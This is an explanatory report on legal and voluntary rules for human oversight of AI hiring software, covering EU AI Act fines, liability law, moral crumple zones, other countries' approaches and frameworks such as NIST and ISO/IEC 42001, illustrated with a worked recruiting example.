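Deployers that breach Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 99*. The same maximum applies to providers that breach Article 16, under which they must meet the design requirements, including those in Article 14. For small and medium-sized firms and small mid-caps, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

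| Invented company | Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vendor | €20 million | €0.6 million | €0.6 million |
| Small mid-cap vendor | €120 million | €3.6 million | €3.6 million |
| Large employer | €400 million | €12 million | €15 million |
| Very large employer | €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |

The maximum fine can therefore rise sharply as soon as a company becomes too big for the mid-cap rule. For a company with a turnover of €150 million, it rises from €4.5 million to €15 million.

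These are upper limits. When setting a fine, the authority considers how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, whether the company acted deliberately or negligently, and what it did to limit the harm. It also considers the company's technical and organisational measures, so an employer that tested its recruiters and corrected the problems it found should fare better than one that only appointed them.

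Misleading an authority is a separate breach, with a maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. If the employer with a turnover of €2 billion told an authority that its recruiters read every file when its logs showed that they did not, it could face a fine of up to €20 million for that breach alone.

The Act's list of fines omits some breaches, including failure to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, and member states set the penalties for these. They also decide how far to fine public bodies, so a town council might face no fine for inadequate human oversight that would cost a private employer millions.

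The fines' deterrent effect depends on how likely enforcement is. Giving recruiters 30 seconds a file instead of four minutes saves the employer 3,150 hours a year, or €126,000 if an hour costs €40. If the likely fine were €1 million, careful review would be cheaper only if the authority had at least a 13% chance of catching the employer in a given year. This leaves out lawsuits and bad publicity, but a large maximum fine will do little to deter employers if authorities rarely investigate.

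### Penalties in contracts

Fines go to public funds, so a customer may also want a contract clause that requires the vendor to pay the customer if oversight fails. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a formal model of such penalty clauses from September 2026, examines how large the promised payment must be and how much of it courts will enforce. It does not address the right size of an Article 99 fine.

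Suppose a company sells work produced by AI and promises that competent people stand behind it. The customer can't see whether they do, but a company with capable people can afford to promise a larger payment for failures. If a failure costs the customer *v* and the customer can prove a share *θ* of failures, the payment *L* must satisfy:

L ≥ v ÷ θ

If each failure costs the customer €100,000 and the customer can prove half of them, the company must pay €200,000 for each proven failure to cover the customer's losses on average. A promise to pay this much is useful only if the company can afford it and a court will enforce it.

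English courts may enforce a payment above the actual loss if it is not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the customer. Bauer suggests that this test could become circular, because courts would recognise an interest in maintaining human oversight only if customers were paying for it, and customers would pay only if courts enforced the promises. The market could therefore settle either on plain compensation or on a higher multiple of the loss. In Bauer's model, the dividing line for England is 1.77 times the loss.

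The formula is sound and shows why such promises would work badly in hiring. An employer rarely finds out that it rejected a good applicant. If it could prove only one failure in ten, the vendor would have to pay ten times the loss. The figure of 1.77 is much weaker. Bauer calibrated the model instead of estimating it from market data, and knows of no court that has recognised the interest the figure depends on. A computer has checked part of the model's logic, but that can't show how judges will decide.

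Employers can avoid much of this problem by tying the price to a test result. For example, the contract could reduce the licence fee if trained recruiters, spending four minutes on each file, catch fewer than 80% of planted errors using the vendor's screen.

### Who can claim compensation

The AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove that an AI system caused harm. The Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme in February 2025. The loss may matter less than it seems. Wilson and colleagues note that citizens' groups had already criticised the proposal for protecting commercial secrets and leaving claimants with a heavy burden of proof.

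The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, is more useful to people who suffer physical harm. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that come onto the market after that date.

If a new insulin pump recommends a dangerous dose and a doctor approves it, an injured patient who sues the manufacturer must show that the pump was defective and caused the injury. The court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if the pump breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. Once the AI Act's duties apply to medical devices in August 2028, the lack of a way to stop the pump safely could be such a breach. The court can also presume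 a defect, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

A manufacturer's liability to the patient doesn't shrink because the doctor also made a mistake, although the manufacturer may be able to recover some of the compensation from the doctor or hospital under national law. This gives manufacturers a reason to fix a bad design instead of relying on doctors to catch its errors.

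The directive doesn't help the warehouse applicant whose forklift licence the software missed. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a lost job or discrimination by itself. She could seek compensation under the GDPR if the rejection was unlawfully automated, but she would have to prove that the breach caused her damage, which is difficult if the employer can argue that it would have hired someone else anyway. She could also seek compensation under national discrimination law if she was treated worse because of her sex or ethnic origin.

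### The overseer as a "moral crumple zone"

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The operator is closest to the accident but may have had little control over it. The title refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

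One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent a signal to close a valve, but the valve stayed open. Operators who relied on the panel misunderstood what was happening, and early accounts focused on their mistakes. Another case is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly manually in confusing conditions. The operators made mistakes in both cases, but Elish objects to explanations that stop at those mistakes and ignore how the design made them more likely.

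The AI Act partly addresses this argument because its duties and fines apply to "operators", a term that includes providers and deployers but not their employees acting as overseers. An authority therefore can't use Article 99 to fine a recruiter for missing an error.

The Act doesn't stop an employer from disciplining a recruiter who misses the software's errors, or a patient from suing a doctor under national law. The evidence may also be skewed against the recruiter, because the software's log records her name beside every error she missed but not her managers' decision to halve her review time. An employer that wants a fair investigation should keep the logs together with records of staffing decisions and recruiters' requests for more time.

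The vendor can also shift blame onto the employer. It could sell a system with a confusing screen, instruct users to "verify every recommendation carefully", and then cite that instruction when recruiters miss errors. The instruction doesn't excuse the vendor if people can't oversee the system effectively. The vendor's user tests are the best evidence of whether they can, so the employer should ask for the results before signing the contract.

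Before blaming a recruiter, the employer can give other trained recruiters comparable files to review using the same screen and time limit. If they miss the same kinds of error about as often, disciplining her will not protect future applicants, and the employer needs to change the working conditions or the software.

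## Why some governments only recommend oversight

Outside the EU, an employer can often use the same ranking software without any AI-specific duty to have people oversee it. Many governments publish advice on oversight and leave the rest to existing law.

Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, divides countries into two groups. The US federal government, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and India adapt each sector's rules to AI, while the EU, South Korea and Vietnam apply one set of AI rules to every sector. Park, a law professor in Seoul, advised the Korean government against copying the EU and later helped draft changes to Korea's law, so the paper is partly a participant's account.

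| Place | General AI law requiring human oversight? | What an employer using the ranking software owes |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No, but federal agencies must oversee their own high-impact AI | Compliance with existing discrimination law |
| Colorado | No | From January 2027, notice and a human review on request |
| United Kingdom | No | Safeguards if no person is meaningfully involved |
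| Japan | No | Cooperation with government policy, without fines |
| Singapore, Australia, India | No | Compliance with existing law |
| South Korea | Yes, since January 2026 | Probably no oversight duty under the AI law |

A country without a general AI law may still require a person to take part in some decisions. Langer and colleagues list Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries with such rules, though these rules are less specific than Article 14.

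### The United States

Congress has passed no general law on AI, and the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary. But federal agencies must follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, train the people who operate them and ensure suitable human oversight. They had a year to comply and must stop using systems that fall short, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. A federal agency that screened applicants with the ranking software would probably have to oversee it, while a private employer would not.

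The Trump administration has also tried to stop states from writing their own rules. Park recounts that a ten-year ban on state AI regulation was part of a 2025 budget bill until the Senate removed it. That December, President Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so whether these laws survive depends on judges and Congress.

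Colorado's 2024 AI act, which covered high-risk systems in general, was due to start in February 2026. The state postponed it to June, then replaced it in May before any court ruled, so it never applied. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) considers the federal task force a likely cause. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes broader concerns about overregulation and cites the EU's agreement to delay its own Act as another sign of them. The new law drops the requirement for impact assessments. It also drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

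The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The act does not make that date conditional on the attorney general finishing the necessary rules, although Skadden says it does. A pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could still delay the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

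Under the new act, an employer must tell applicants that it uses the software and describe the software's role within 30 days of rejecting someone. The applicant can then ask for "meaningful human review", which the employer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training and the authority to change the decision. She must consider the available primary evidence, which for a job application presumably includes the CV, and must not default to the software's output, as a recruiter who clicks "confirm all" would.

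The definition is good, but it may apply to few files. If 10% of the rejected applicants asked for a review, and they were no more likely than the others to have been wrongly rejected, recruiters would see about 22 of the 225 errors, as with a random 10% sample. People with good applications may be more likely to ask, but the warehouse applicant may not realise that the software missed her forklift licence, because a description of the software's role need not mention the licence.

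### The United Kingdom and the Asia-Pacific

The UK government's 2023 white paper set out five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. One concerns people's ability to contest outcomes and obtain redress, but human oversight is not a separate principle.

Britain does have binding rules on automated decisions in its data protection law, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed them. Since February 2026, companies have generally been able to make significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement, provided they inform those people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. An employer could therefore automate the rejection of 4,500 job applicants more easily in Britain than in Spain, where it would first need one of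 the GDPR's exceptions.

Japan's 2025 AI law promotes research and use. The government can investigate harmful uses and issue guidance. Companies are expected to cooperate, but the law sets no fines for poor oversight.

Singapore's 2023 AI strategy argues that different uses of AI need different treatment, and contrasts AI that improves video games with AI that helps managers select job candidates. The government therefore recognises that hiring is a sensitive use, but it has not passed a general law requiring employers to oversee hiring software.

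In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including one on human control and intervention. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 set them aside in favour of existing laws and voluntary guidance. India's guidelines of November 2025 conclude that a separate AI law is not needed "given the current assessment of risks". They add that regulators must enforce existing laws promptly and consistently, so India's approach depends on enforcement as much as the EU's does.

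### South Korea's binding duty

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation, lists hiring and loan decisions among the areas where AI can be "high-impact". Companies that provide high-impact AI must manage its risks, plan how to explain its results and arrange human management and oversight. The science ministry sets out the details of these measures, but under Article 34 it can only recommend that companies follow those details. Companies have a weaker duty on impact assessments, which they must only "make efforts" to carry out, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

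The ministry's guidelines narrow the duty further. According to Park, they treat hiring software as high-impact only when hiring is fully automated. A Korean employer can therefore probably keep its ranking software out of this class by having recruiters make the final decisions, and the AI law then doesn't require anyone to check whether they catch errors. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, such software would still be high-risk.

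The ministry also interprets the law as covering companies that supply AI, but not those that only use it. Park gives the example of a developer whose hiring software reaches an employer through a reseller. In the EU, the developer and the employer both have duties that protect applicants. In Korea, the developer and the reseller must protect the employer, which counts as a "user". Yet the employer decides how much time its recruiters have and whether they may disagree with the software. Korean critics have objected to this classification, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*. A presidential council has since told the ministry to prepare amendments.

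The maximum fine under Korea's AI Framework Act is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists failure to give advance notice about AI among the breaches that can lead to a fine. For inadequate oversight, the ministry would first have to order the company to correct the problem, and could fine it if it ignored the order.

The ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes official documents that compare the intended effect to a regulatory moratorium. The grace period is due to end in January 2027, but the Korea Enterprises Federation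 has asked the government to extend it, according to 김 (2026), in *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다*, a newspaper report. The federation argues that fining companies before the detailed criteria are settled would cause confusion.

### Whether the technology changes too fast

One argument for recommendations is that a fixed rule may be out of date before it applies. The EU took more than three years to turn the Commission's proposal into the AI Act, and it needed another law to change the starting dates. A government can revise guidance much faster.

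Late standards and preparations caused the EU's delay, and the wording of Article 14 didn't change. The delay is therefore better evidence that a general duty is hard to apply without detailed standards than that the duty is obsolete.

Specific rules become outdated faster than general duties, which can last a long time. A 1995 EU directive restricted fully automated decisions long before employers could buy today's CV-screening software, and EU law still restricts them. A rule requiring a person to approve every step, however, might suit software that makes one recommendation per applicant but not an AI agent that takes many steps.

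*고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) counted nine bills to amend Korea's AI law in about six weeks last summer. One would require companies to set limits on an AI agent's authority in advance, and another would classify AI that strongly influences the management of workers as high-impact. The bills suggest that the law already needs updating, but also that legislators are willing to update it.

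So the argument is a strong objection to rules that prescribe a particular screen or approval step, but a weak one to a duty to ensure that someone can notice and reverse a wrong rejection.

### Whether existing law is enough

Laws and regulators already cover hospitals, banks and employers, and a general AI law can duplicate them. Park argues that harm from AI is often inseparable from older kinds of harm in the same field, so oversight should vary by field. For decisions about people's rights, Park would keep a human in the loop and give the duty to the organisation making the decision. For safety systems, Park prefers a human on the loop, with the developer responsible for intervening in emergencies.

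The EU partly accepts this reasoning, since it now leaves most AI requirements for machinery to its machinery law.

Existing law can also apply to software vendors. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant to pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screens applications for employers. The judge accepted that a vendor could be liable as the employers' agent.

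But discrimination law doesn't cover every wrong rejection. If the ranking software misses forklift licences in the side columns of CVs, whoever the applicants are, the people it rejects may have no claim. A defender of existing law can answer that employers have never had a general duty to read CVs carefully, and can ask why the law should be stricter about software than about a careless recruiter who misses the same licence.

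The best argument for a specific duty to oversee hiring software is that a careless recruiter affects one employer's applicants, while a software fault can affect applicants to every employer that buys the product. If the software misreads CVs with two columns, for example, someone who uses that layout might be rejected across a whole industry without learning why. This justifies a specific duty for widely used software, but it is a weaker reason to regulate a tool that one small company built for itself.

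### What oversight costs

Governments that only recommend oversight often worry that a legal duty would deter investment and burden small firms. The European Commission estimated the costs when it proposed the AI Act in 2021:

| Cost | Commission's estimate |
|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000 | €6,000 to €7,000 |
| Verifying compliance | €3,000 to €7,500 |
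| The deployer's staff time for human oversight | €5,000 to €8,000 a year |

The last estimate is far too low for the hiring example. Reviewing every file for four minutes would take 3,600 hours a year and cost €144,000 at €40 an hour. A budget of €8,000 would cover the review of only 250 of the 4,500 files each month. The Commission's figure is an average across many uses, some with far fewer decisions to review, so it is a poor basis for planning one company's staffing.

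However, the €144,000 is not all an extra cost of the AI Act, because without the software the recruiters would spend just as long reading applications. The GDPR may already require much of this reading.

Set-up costs are a more serious problem for small vendors. A study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up. For a start-up with an annual turnover of €1 million, that is about a fifth to a third of turnover. The EU has since simplified some requirements for smaller firms, which reduces this burden but doesn't remove it.

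Critics of the Act produced much higher cost estimates. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calculated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's study objected that the think tank had applied the costs of high-risk systems to AI investment in general. They also pointed out that many companies already did some of the required work.

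The EU also cited compliance costs when it postponed the high-risk duties, but it kept the oversight duty. It judged that the duties should not start before companies had standards to follow.

The cost argument for recommending oversight instead of requiring it also has a problem, because companies that follow the advice properly need as many hours from their recruiters as they would under a legal duty. A recommendation can save them paperwork and outside assessments, but any other savings come from companies that do less oversight. A government can reasonably prefer less oversight for low-risk uses, but it can't also count on the protection of full oversight.

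### Whether to require something that may not work

The experiments on automation bias, and the criticism of oversight laws that Ben Green bases on such findings, provide a stronger argument against a legal duty. Langer and colleagues add that some requirements are hard to turn into tests. For example, definitions of fairness can conflict, so an overseer can't satisfy all of them. They expect the uncertainty to affect small businesses most, some of which may hesitate to use AI at all.

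ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) criticises the Korean law for requiring procedures instead of measuring performance. ITIF is a US think tank that generally favours light regulation. For hiring software, a performance-based rule could require an employer to show how many wrong rejections remain after review, and a regulator would learn more from that than from a document naming the overseer.

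But the same evidence counts against recommending oversight. If people can't catch the software's errors, voluntary review gives applicants no more protection than compulsory review. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm.

Uncertainty about whether oversight works is a reason to require tests, or to forbid some uses until someone has tested them. It justifies only recommending oversight if testing would be a greater burden than the likely harm. That may be true of software that sorts meeting notes, but it seems unlikely for software that recommends rejecting 4,500 people a month, when a test with 100 planted errors takes less than seven hours of reading.

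### Competition for industry

Governments also fear that AI companies will invest elsewhere. Park describes a broad move towards lighter rules since 2025: Canada's AI bill lapsed, the US vice president criticised the EU's approach at a summit in Paris, and Korea set out to become one of the world's top three AI powers. IAPP notes that Korea renamed its National AI Committee the National AI *Strategy* Committee, and sees this as a shift from oversight to growth.

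These examples show that governments believe they are competing for companies, but not that oversight duties drive companies away. The US trade guide still calls Korea attractive, because the government combines regulation with support for industry and a transition period. The guide is likely to be optimistic because it is meant to encourage exports, but it doesn't present Korea's oversight rules as a reason for American companies to avoid the country.

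Companies also can't easily avoid the AI Act by moving abroad, because it applies where people use the software. A vendor in Tokyo that sells hiring software to a Spanish employer will have to comply, and the employer can't avoid the Act by buying from Japan. A hospital in Lyon can't relocate because its patients are there. The competition argument is stronger for decisions about where to train models and launch products first than for rules on how employers supervise their recruiters.

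Trade pressure may influence a government even if no company relocates. Park reports that Korea considered American technology companies' views carefully, partly because of its alliance with the United States and possible trade disputes. A government that wants to avoid a conflict with an ally may therefore only recommend oversight, whatever its own view of it.

Supporters of binding rules can have other motives too. Park argues that Korea's science ministry chose a general AI law partly to extend its authority into other ministries' fields. The law may still be a good one, but such motives are a reason to judge a rule by what it requires and how well the government enforces it.

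### When recommendations bind and laws do not

A recommendation can become compulsory when a government buys software. A companion memorandum to M-25-21 directs US agencies to write contract terms that help them meet the requirements for high-impact AI. A vendor that refuses those terms loses the sale. In Korea, public bodies must give priority to products that have undergone an impact assessment, which gives vendors that want public contracts a reason to do more than the "efforts" the law requires.

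Regulators and courts can also give guidance legal weight. The UK's AI principles are not law, but the ICO can fine companies that break the rules on automated decisions. In a negligence case, a judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care may consider whether it followed recognised guidance. Texas's 2025 AI law goes further by giving companies a defence if they discover a violation through internal review and substantially comply with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework.

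Private contracts can also make voluntary frameworks binding. An employer can require its vendor to follow one and claim damages if it doesn't. Colorado's new act, however, voids contract clauses that would make an employer cover a vendor's liability for discrimination resulting from the vendor's own conduct. The act makes an exception if the employer used the software in a way the vendor had not intended and the vendor had supplied the required information.

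A binding duty may have little effect if nobody enforces it. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the state's new act, which covers automated decisions in employment, lending, housing and several other fields. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. The legislature set aside $46,190 to implement the act in the financial year it takes effect, assuming that the attorney general's department would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee, or two days' work a week.

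## Setting up oversight under a voluntary framework

An employer outside the EU could set up oversight of the ranking software by following a voluntary framework. The employer would decide how closely to follow it, and in most cases nobody else would check.

### Roles, tests and shutdown in the NIST framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) covers organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. It sorts 72 desired outcomes into four functions: Govern (policies and responsibilities), Map (context and risks), Measure (testing) and Manage (acting on the results). It describes most outcomes in a single sentence, so the practical advice is in an online companion, the Playbook, which suggests actions for achieving each one.

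Under outcome Govern 3.2, an organisation defines who does what when people and AI work together. NIST recommends distinguishing people who oversee a system from people who use it, and setting proficiency standards and training for both. In the hiring example, recruiters who read CVs alongside the software's recommendations would be users, and a supervisor who watches the results across all vacancies would be an overseer. The AI Act doesn't require this separation. NIST also suggests documenting the "appropriate level of human involvement" but gives no method for choosing it.

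Map 3.4 concerns the skills of the people who work with the system. NIST argues that doctors and other professionals will probably not need to know data science, and that the challenge is to use their expertise without replacing it. It suggests developing a certification procedure for operating the system and involving these professionals in testing it before launch. It also warns of "selective adherence", which means following advice mainly when it matches one's stereotypes.

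Map 3.5 is the main passage on oversight. For high-risk systems, NIST considers it "of vital importance" to evaluate the risks and the effectiveness of oversight before deployment. It recommends that organisations test under conditions similar to real use, check that their oversight practices are valid and reliable, and test again after extensive changes. The Playbook doesn't prescribe a method, but a test with planted errors would fit. The passage is more explicit about testing oversight than Article 26, which doesn't tell deployers to measure how many errors their overseers catch. Its references include Green's argument against oversight requirements and Elish's work on moral crumple zones.

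In Manage 2.4, NIST distinguishes three ways to shut a system down: bypassing, disengaging and deactivating it. An organisation may need to take one of these steps when, for example, the risks exceed its tolerance or it can't put a fix in place in time. It should set the thresholds in advance, assign responsibility, keep a backup process and preserve the records. After a shutdown, it should look for the root cause and decide what has to change before the system can return.

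The weakness is that each organisation sets its own risk tolerance, the level of risk above which it will not use the system. NIST recommends keeping that decision independent of financial interests, but an employer could decide that missing 200 of the 225 wrong rejections is tolerable, document this and still carry out every suggested action.

The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) turns the framework into rules for the state's own staff. Checking a sample may be enough for repetitive tasks such as converting scanned pages into text, while higher-risk uses need a more detailed analysis. Before releasing work produced with AI, a reviewer should be able to say honestly, "I am responsible for this. If this is wrong, it's on me". This statement is a useful prompt for a reviewer who hasn't read the file. It could also leave her with the blame if her managers gave her no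 time to read it, so she should be free to withhold approval for that reason.

### The revision of the NIST framework

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 for public comment. The draft keeps the four functions but is called the SI Risk Management Framework, after "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. NIST will update the Playbook only after it has revised the framework, so the current advice on oversight is still the advice for version 1.0.

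Human oversight is not among the topics NIST had to remove. NIST is more likely to drop the Playbook's advice to build demographically diverse teams. Even then, an American employer would have reason to compare how many errors its recruiters catch for different ethnic groups, because discrimination law applies regardless of what the framework contains.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) is an international standard with requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits an organisation uses to manage its AI. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can adopt it.

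An annex lists controls for managing AI risks, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out. Oversight gets little space. The guidance on responsible use suggests human reviewers with the authority to override the system, but leaves the organisation to work out how many it needs and how long they should spend on each file.

Unlike NIST's framework, the standard allows organizations to be certified. Independent bodies issue the certificate after an audit, and a newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for those bodies. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*, an online guide, describes certification as credible only since the second half of 2025, when ISO/IEC 42006 was in place.

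The certificate confirms that the organisation's management system meets the standard for the activities it covers, but not that a product is accurate or that anyone catches its errors. Suppose the employer tests its recruiters, finds that they miss 90 wrong rejections a month, records the result and plans more training. An auditor could reasonably regard this as a working management system, even if the next test finds that they still miss 85.

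A buyer should therefore read the scope on a vendor's certificate, because it may leave out the hiring product. Even a certificate that includes the product doesn't cover the employer's recruiters. ISO/IEC 42001 is now also a European standard, and a Slovenian edition appeared in May 2026, but this status doesn't give organizations that use it a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

An employer that uses both frameworks can reuse some of its paperwork. NIST has matched the outcomes in its framework to clauses in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. For example, it pairs the periodic review of risk management with the clauses on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment. ISO (2025) also sells a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, for assessing how an AI system affects people, from design to use. An employer could use it to check early whether the software misjudges foreign certificates.

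### A draft standard on oversight itself

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), numbered 42105, is more directly relevant, but the final version does not appear to have come out yet. It is for all types of organisation and defines oversight as human control and monitoring of AI systems. It extends an earlier technical specification on how people can control automated AI systems. The draft reached the enquiry stage in November 2025, and the German consultation on the ISO/IEC text closed on 16 February 2026.

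Langer and colleagues expect Article 14 to shape part of the new oversight standards, so ISO/IEC 42105 may suit European companies well. But it will offer guidance rather than requirements, so auditors could not certify a company against it. It is also separate from the draft European standard on human oversight.

### Singapore's method

NIST leaves open how closely a person should be involved in each decision. The second edition of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework (2020) gives a method for choosing. The organisation estimates how likely and how severe harm would be, then places the use in a two-by-two matrix. It then decides whether to have a human in the loop, on the loop (Singapore's term is "over the loop") or out of the loop. A human on the loop is like a driver who changes the route a navigation system has planned. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no one can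 override it.

In one of the framework's examples, an online shop recommends products. A poor recommendation does little harm, so the shop can leave people out of the loop. Organisations should also consider whether any harm would be physical, whether it could be reversed and whether human involvement is practical. For instance, a person can't approve every trade in a high-speed financial market.

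The matrix has no numerical boundaries between low and high, so it is more useful for getting an organisation to explain its choice than for making choices consistent across organisations.

In January 2026 Singapore published a separate framework for AI agents. Under it, organisations should first limit an agent's tasks and its access to tools and data, then decide when a person must approve its actions. Suitable checkpoints include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as payments, and unusual behaviour. The framework also covers automation bias, since people may trust an agent more after it has worked well for a while. Organisations should train the people who approve its actions and regularly audit whether their oversight still works.

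This is useful advice for overseeing a recruitment agent, because recruiters who gave approvals carefully in January may be giving them out of habit by June. The employer would still have to decide how often to audit and what result is good enough.

### The OECD, Japan and Australia

The OECD's AI Principles, revised in 2024, call for safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight", and for ways to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm. These are aims for governments and companies, and are too broad for an employer to base a staffing plan on.

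Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, first published in 2024, address developers, providers and business users separately. Under the guidelines, businesses should guard against excessive reliance on AI, including automation bias. To avoid unfair results, they should consider bringing in human judgement at an appropriate point instead of letting the AI decide alone.

The last of the six essential practices in Australia's Guidance for AI Adoption (October 2025) is to maintain human control. The organisation should build in points where people can override the system, train those who oversee it and keep another way of doing critical work. For the ranking software, the alternative would be the plain list of applications sorted by date.

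| Framework | Who acts | What they should do | How specific it is | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | Organisations that build or use AI | Separate roles, test oversight, plan for shutdown | Many actions, no thresholds | The organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that provide or use AI | Run a management system | Detailed on management, brief on oversight | A certification body, if the organisation wants a certificate |
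| ISO/IEC 42105 (draft) | All types of organisation | Follow guidance on control and monitoring | Devoted to oversight | The organisation |
| Singapore, 2020 | Organisations that use AI in decisions | Match human involvement to likely harm | A method without cut-offs | The organisation |
| Singapore, 2026 | Organisations that deploy agents | Set checkpoints and audit them | Examples of checkpoints | The organisation |
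| OECD principles | Governments and companies | Make oversight and override possible | A few sentences | Nobody, for individual companies |
| Japan's guidelines | Developers, providers and business users | Avoid over-reliance, add human judgement | General advice for each role | The organisation |
| Australia's guidance | Organisations that develop or use AI | Keep control, train overseers, plan alternatives | Short practical steps | The organisation |

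### The ranking software under NIST's framework

The employer would start with the Map function, where NIST suggests examining how a change in a model affects how many candidates get an interview. NIST also recommends considering whether a method without AI would be more trustworthy.

In the hiring example, asking that question could lead the employer to end the project, because a full review saves no reading time and the recruiters missed half as many suitable applicants without the recommendations as with them. An employer that followed NIST's advice would need another reason to keep the software.

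Suppose the vendor offers a screen that hides the recommendation until the recruiter has made a provisional choice, and the employer wants to try it. It could proceed as follows:

1. It sets its risk tolerance at 45 missed rejections a month, before anyone sees a test result.
2. It makes the three recruiters responsible for individual files. A supervisor who reviews no files herself watches the totals and can halt the software.
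3. It tests the recruiters with planted errors in the normal queue, at four minutes a file. If they catch only 60 of 100, it doesn't launch.
4. It decides that ten corrections of the same kind in a week will trigger a halt, and that recruiters will then work from the plain list.
5. It repeats the test after each major change to the screen, the software or the team.

The numbers are the employer's own. Another employer could follow the same steps with a tolerance of 150 missed rejections and launch at once.

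### The ranking software under Singapore's method

To use the matrix, the employer has to estimate the probability of harm. One recommended rejection in 20 is wrong, which amounts to 225 people a month, or 2,700 a year. The matrix doesn't specify whether to judge the risk to one applicant, which may seem low, or the total.

Severity is debatable too. A wrong rejection causes no physical injury, and the applicant can apply elsewhere. But she probably won't learn of the mistake, and the employer can't easily undo it once someone else has the job. A cautious employer would call the harm severe and put a recruiter in the loop for every rejection, which would take 300 hours a month.

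Another employer could rate the harm as moderate and put a person over the loop. A supervisor would watch the rejection rates, and recruiters would read a random 10% of the recommended rejections. This would take only 30 hours a month but leave 4,050 rejections unread. Both employers could document a use of the matrix that looks sensible.

The cautious employer would still have to add the time limits, training and tests itself, and NIST's Playbook could help with those.

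### What would satisfy Articles 14 and 26

If the employer brought the five-step arrangement to a Spanish branch after December 2027, the arrangement would meet much of Article 26(2), because the employer has named its overseers, trained and tested them, and given them enough time. The supervisor's power to halt the software also helps to show the authority that the article requires. NIST recommends clarifying people's delegated authority, but the employer would have to decide for itself to protect recruiters who disagree with the software.

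The arrangement would fall short of Article 26 in several ways:

- **Instructions for use.** The employer's own review plan can't replace measures that the vendor's instructions require.
- **Logs.** NIST recommends preserving records after a shutdown, while the Act requires deployers to keep automatic logs for at least six months.
- **Reporting.** NIST suggests that organisations consider sharing incidents with public databases. Under the Act, an employer that suspends the software because of a risk must inform the vendor or distributor and the authority.
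- **Information.** The employer must tell applicants that it uses the software, and must inform affected workers and their representatives before it starts.

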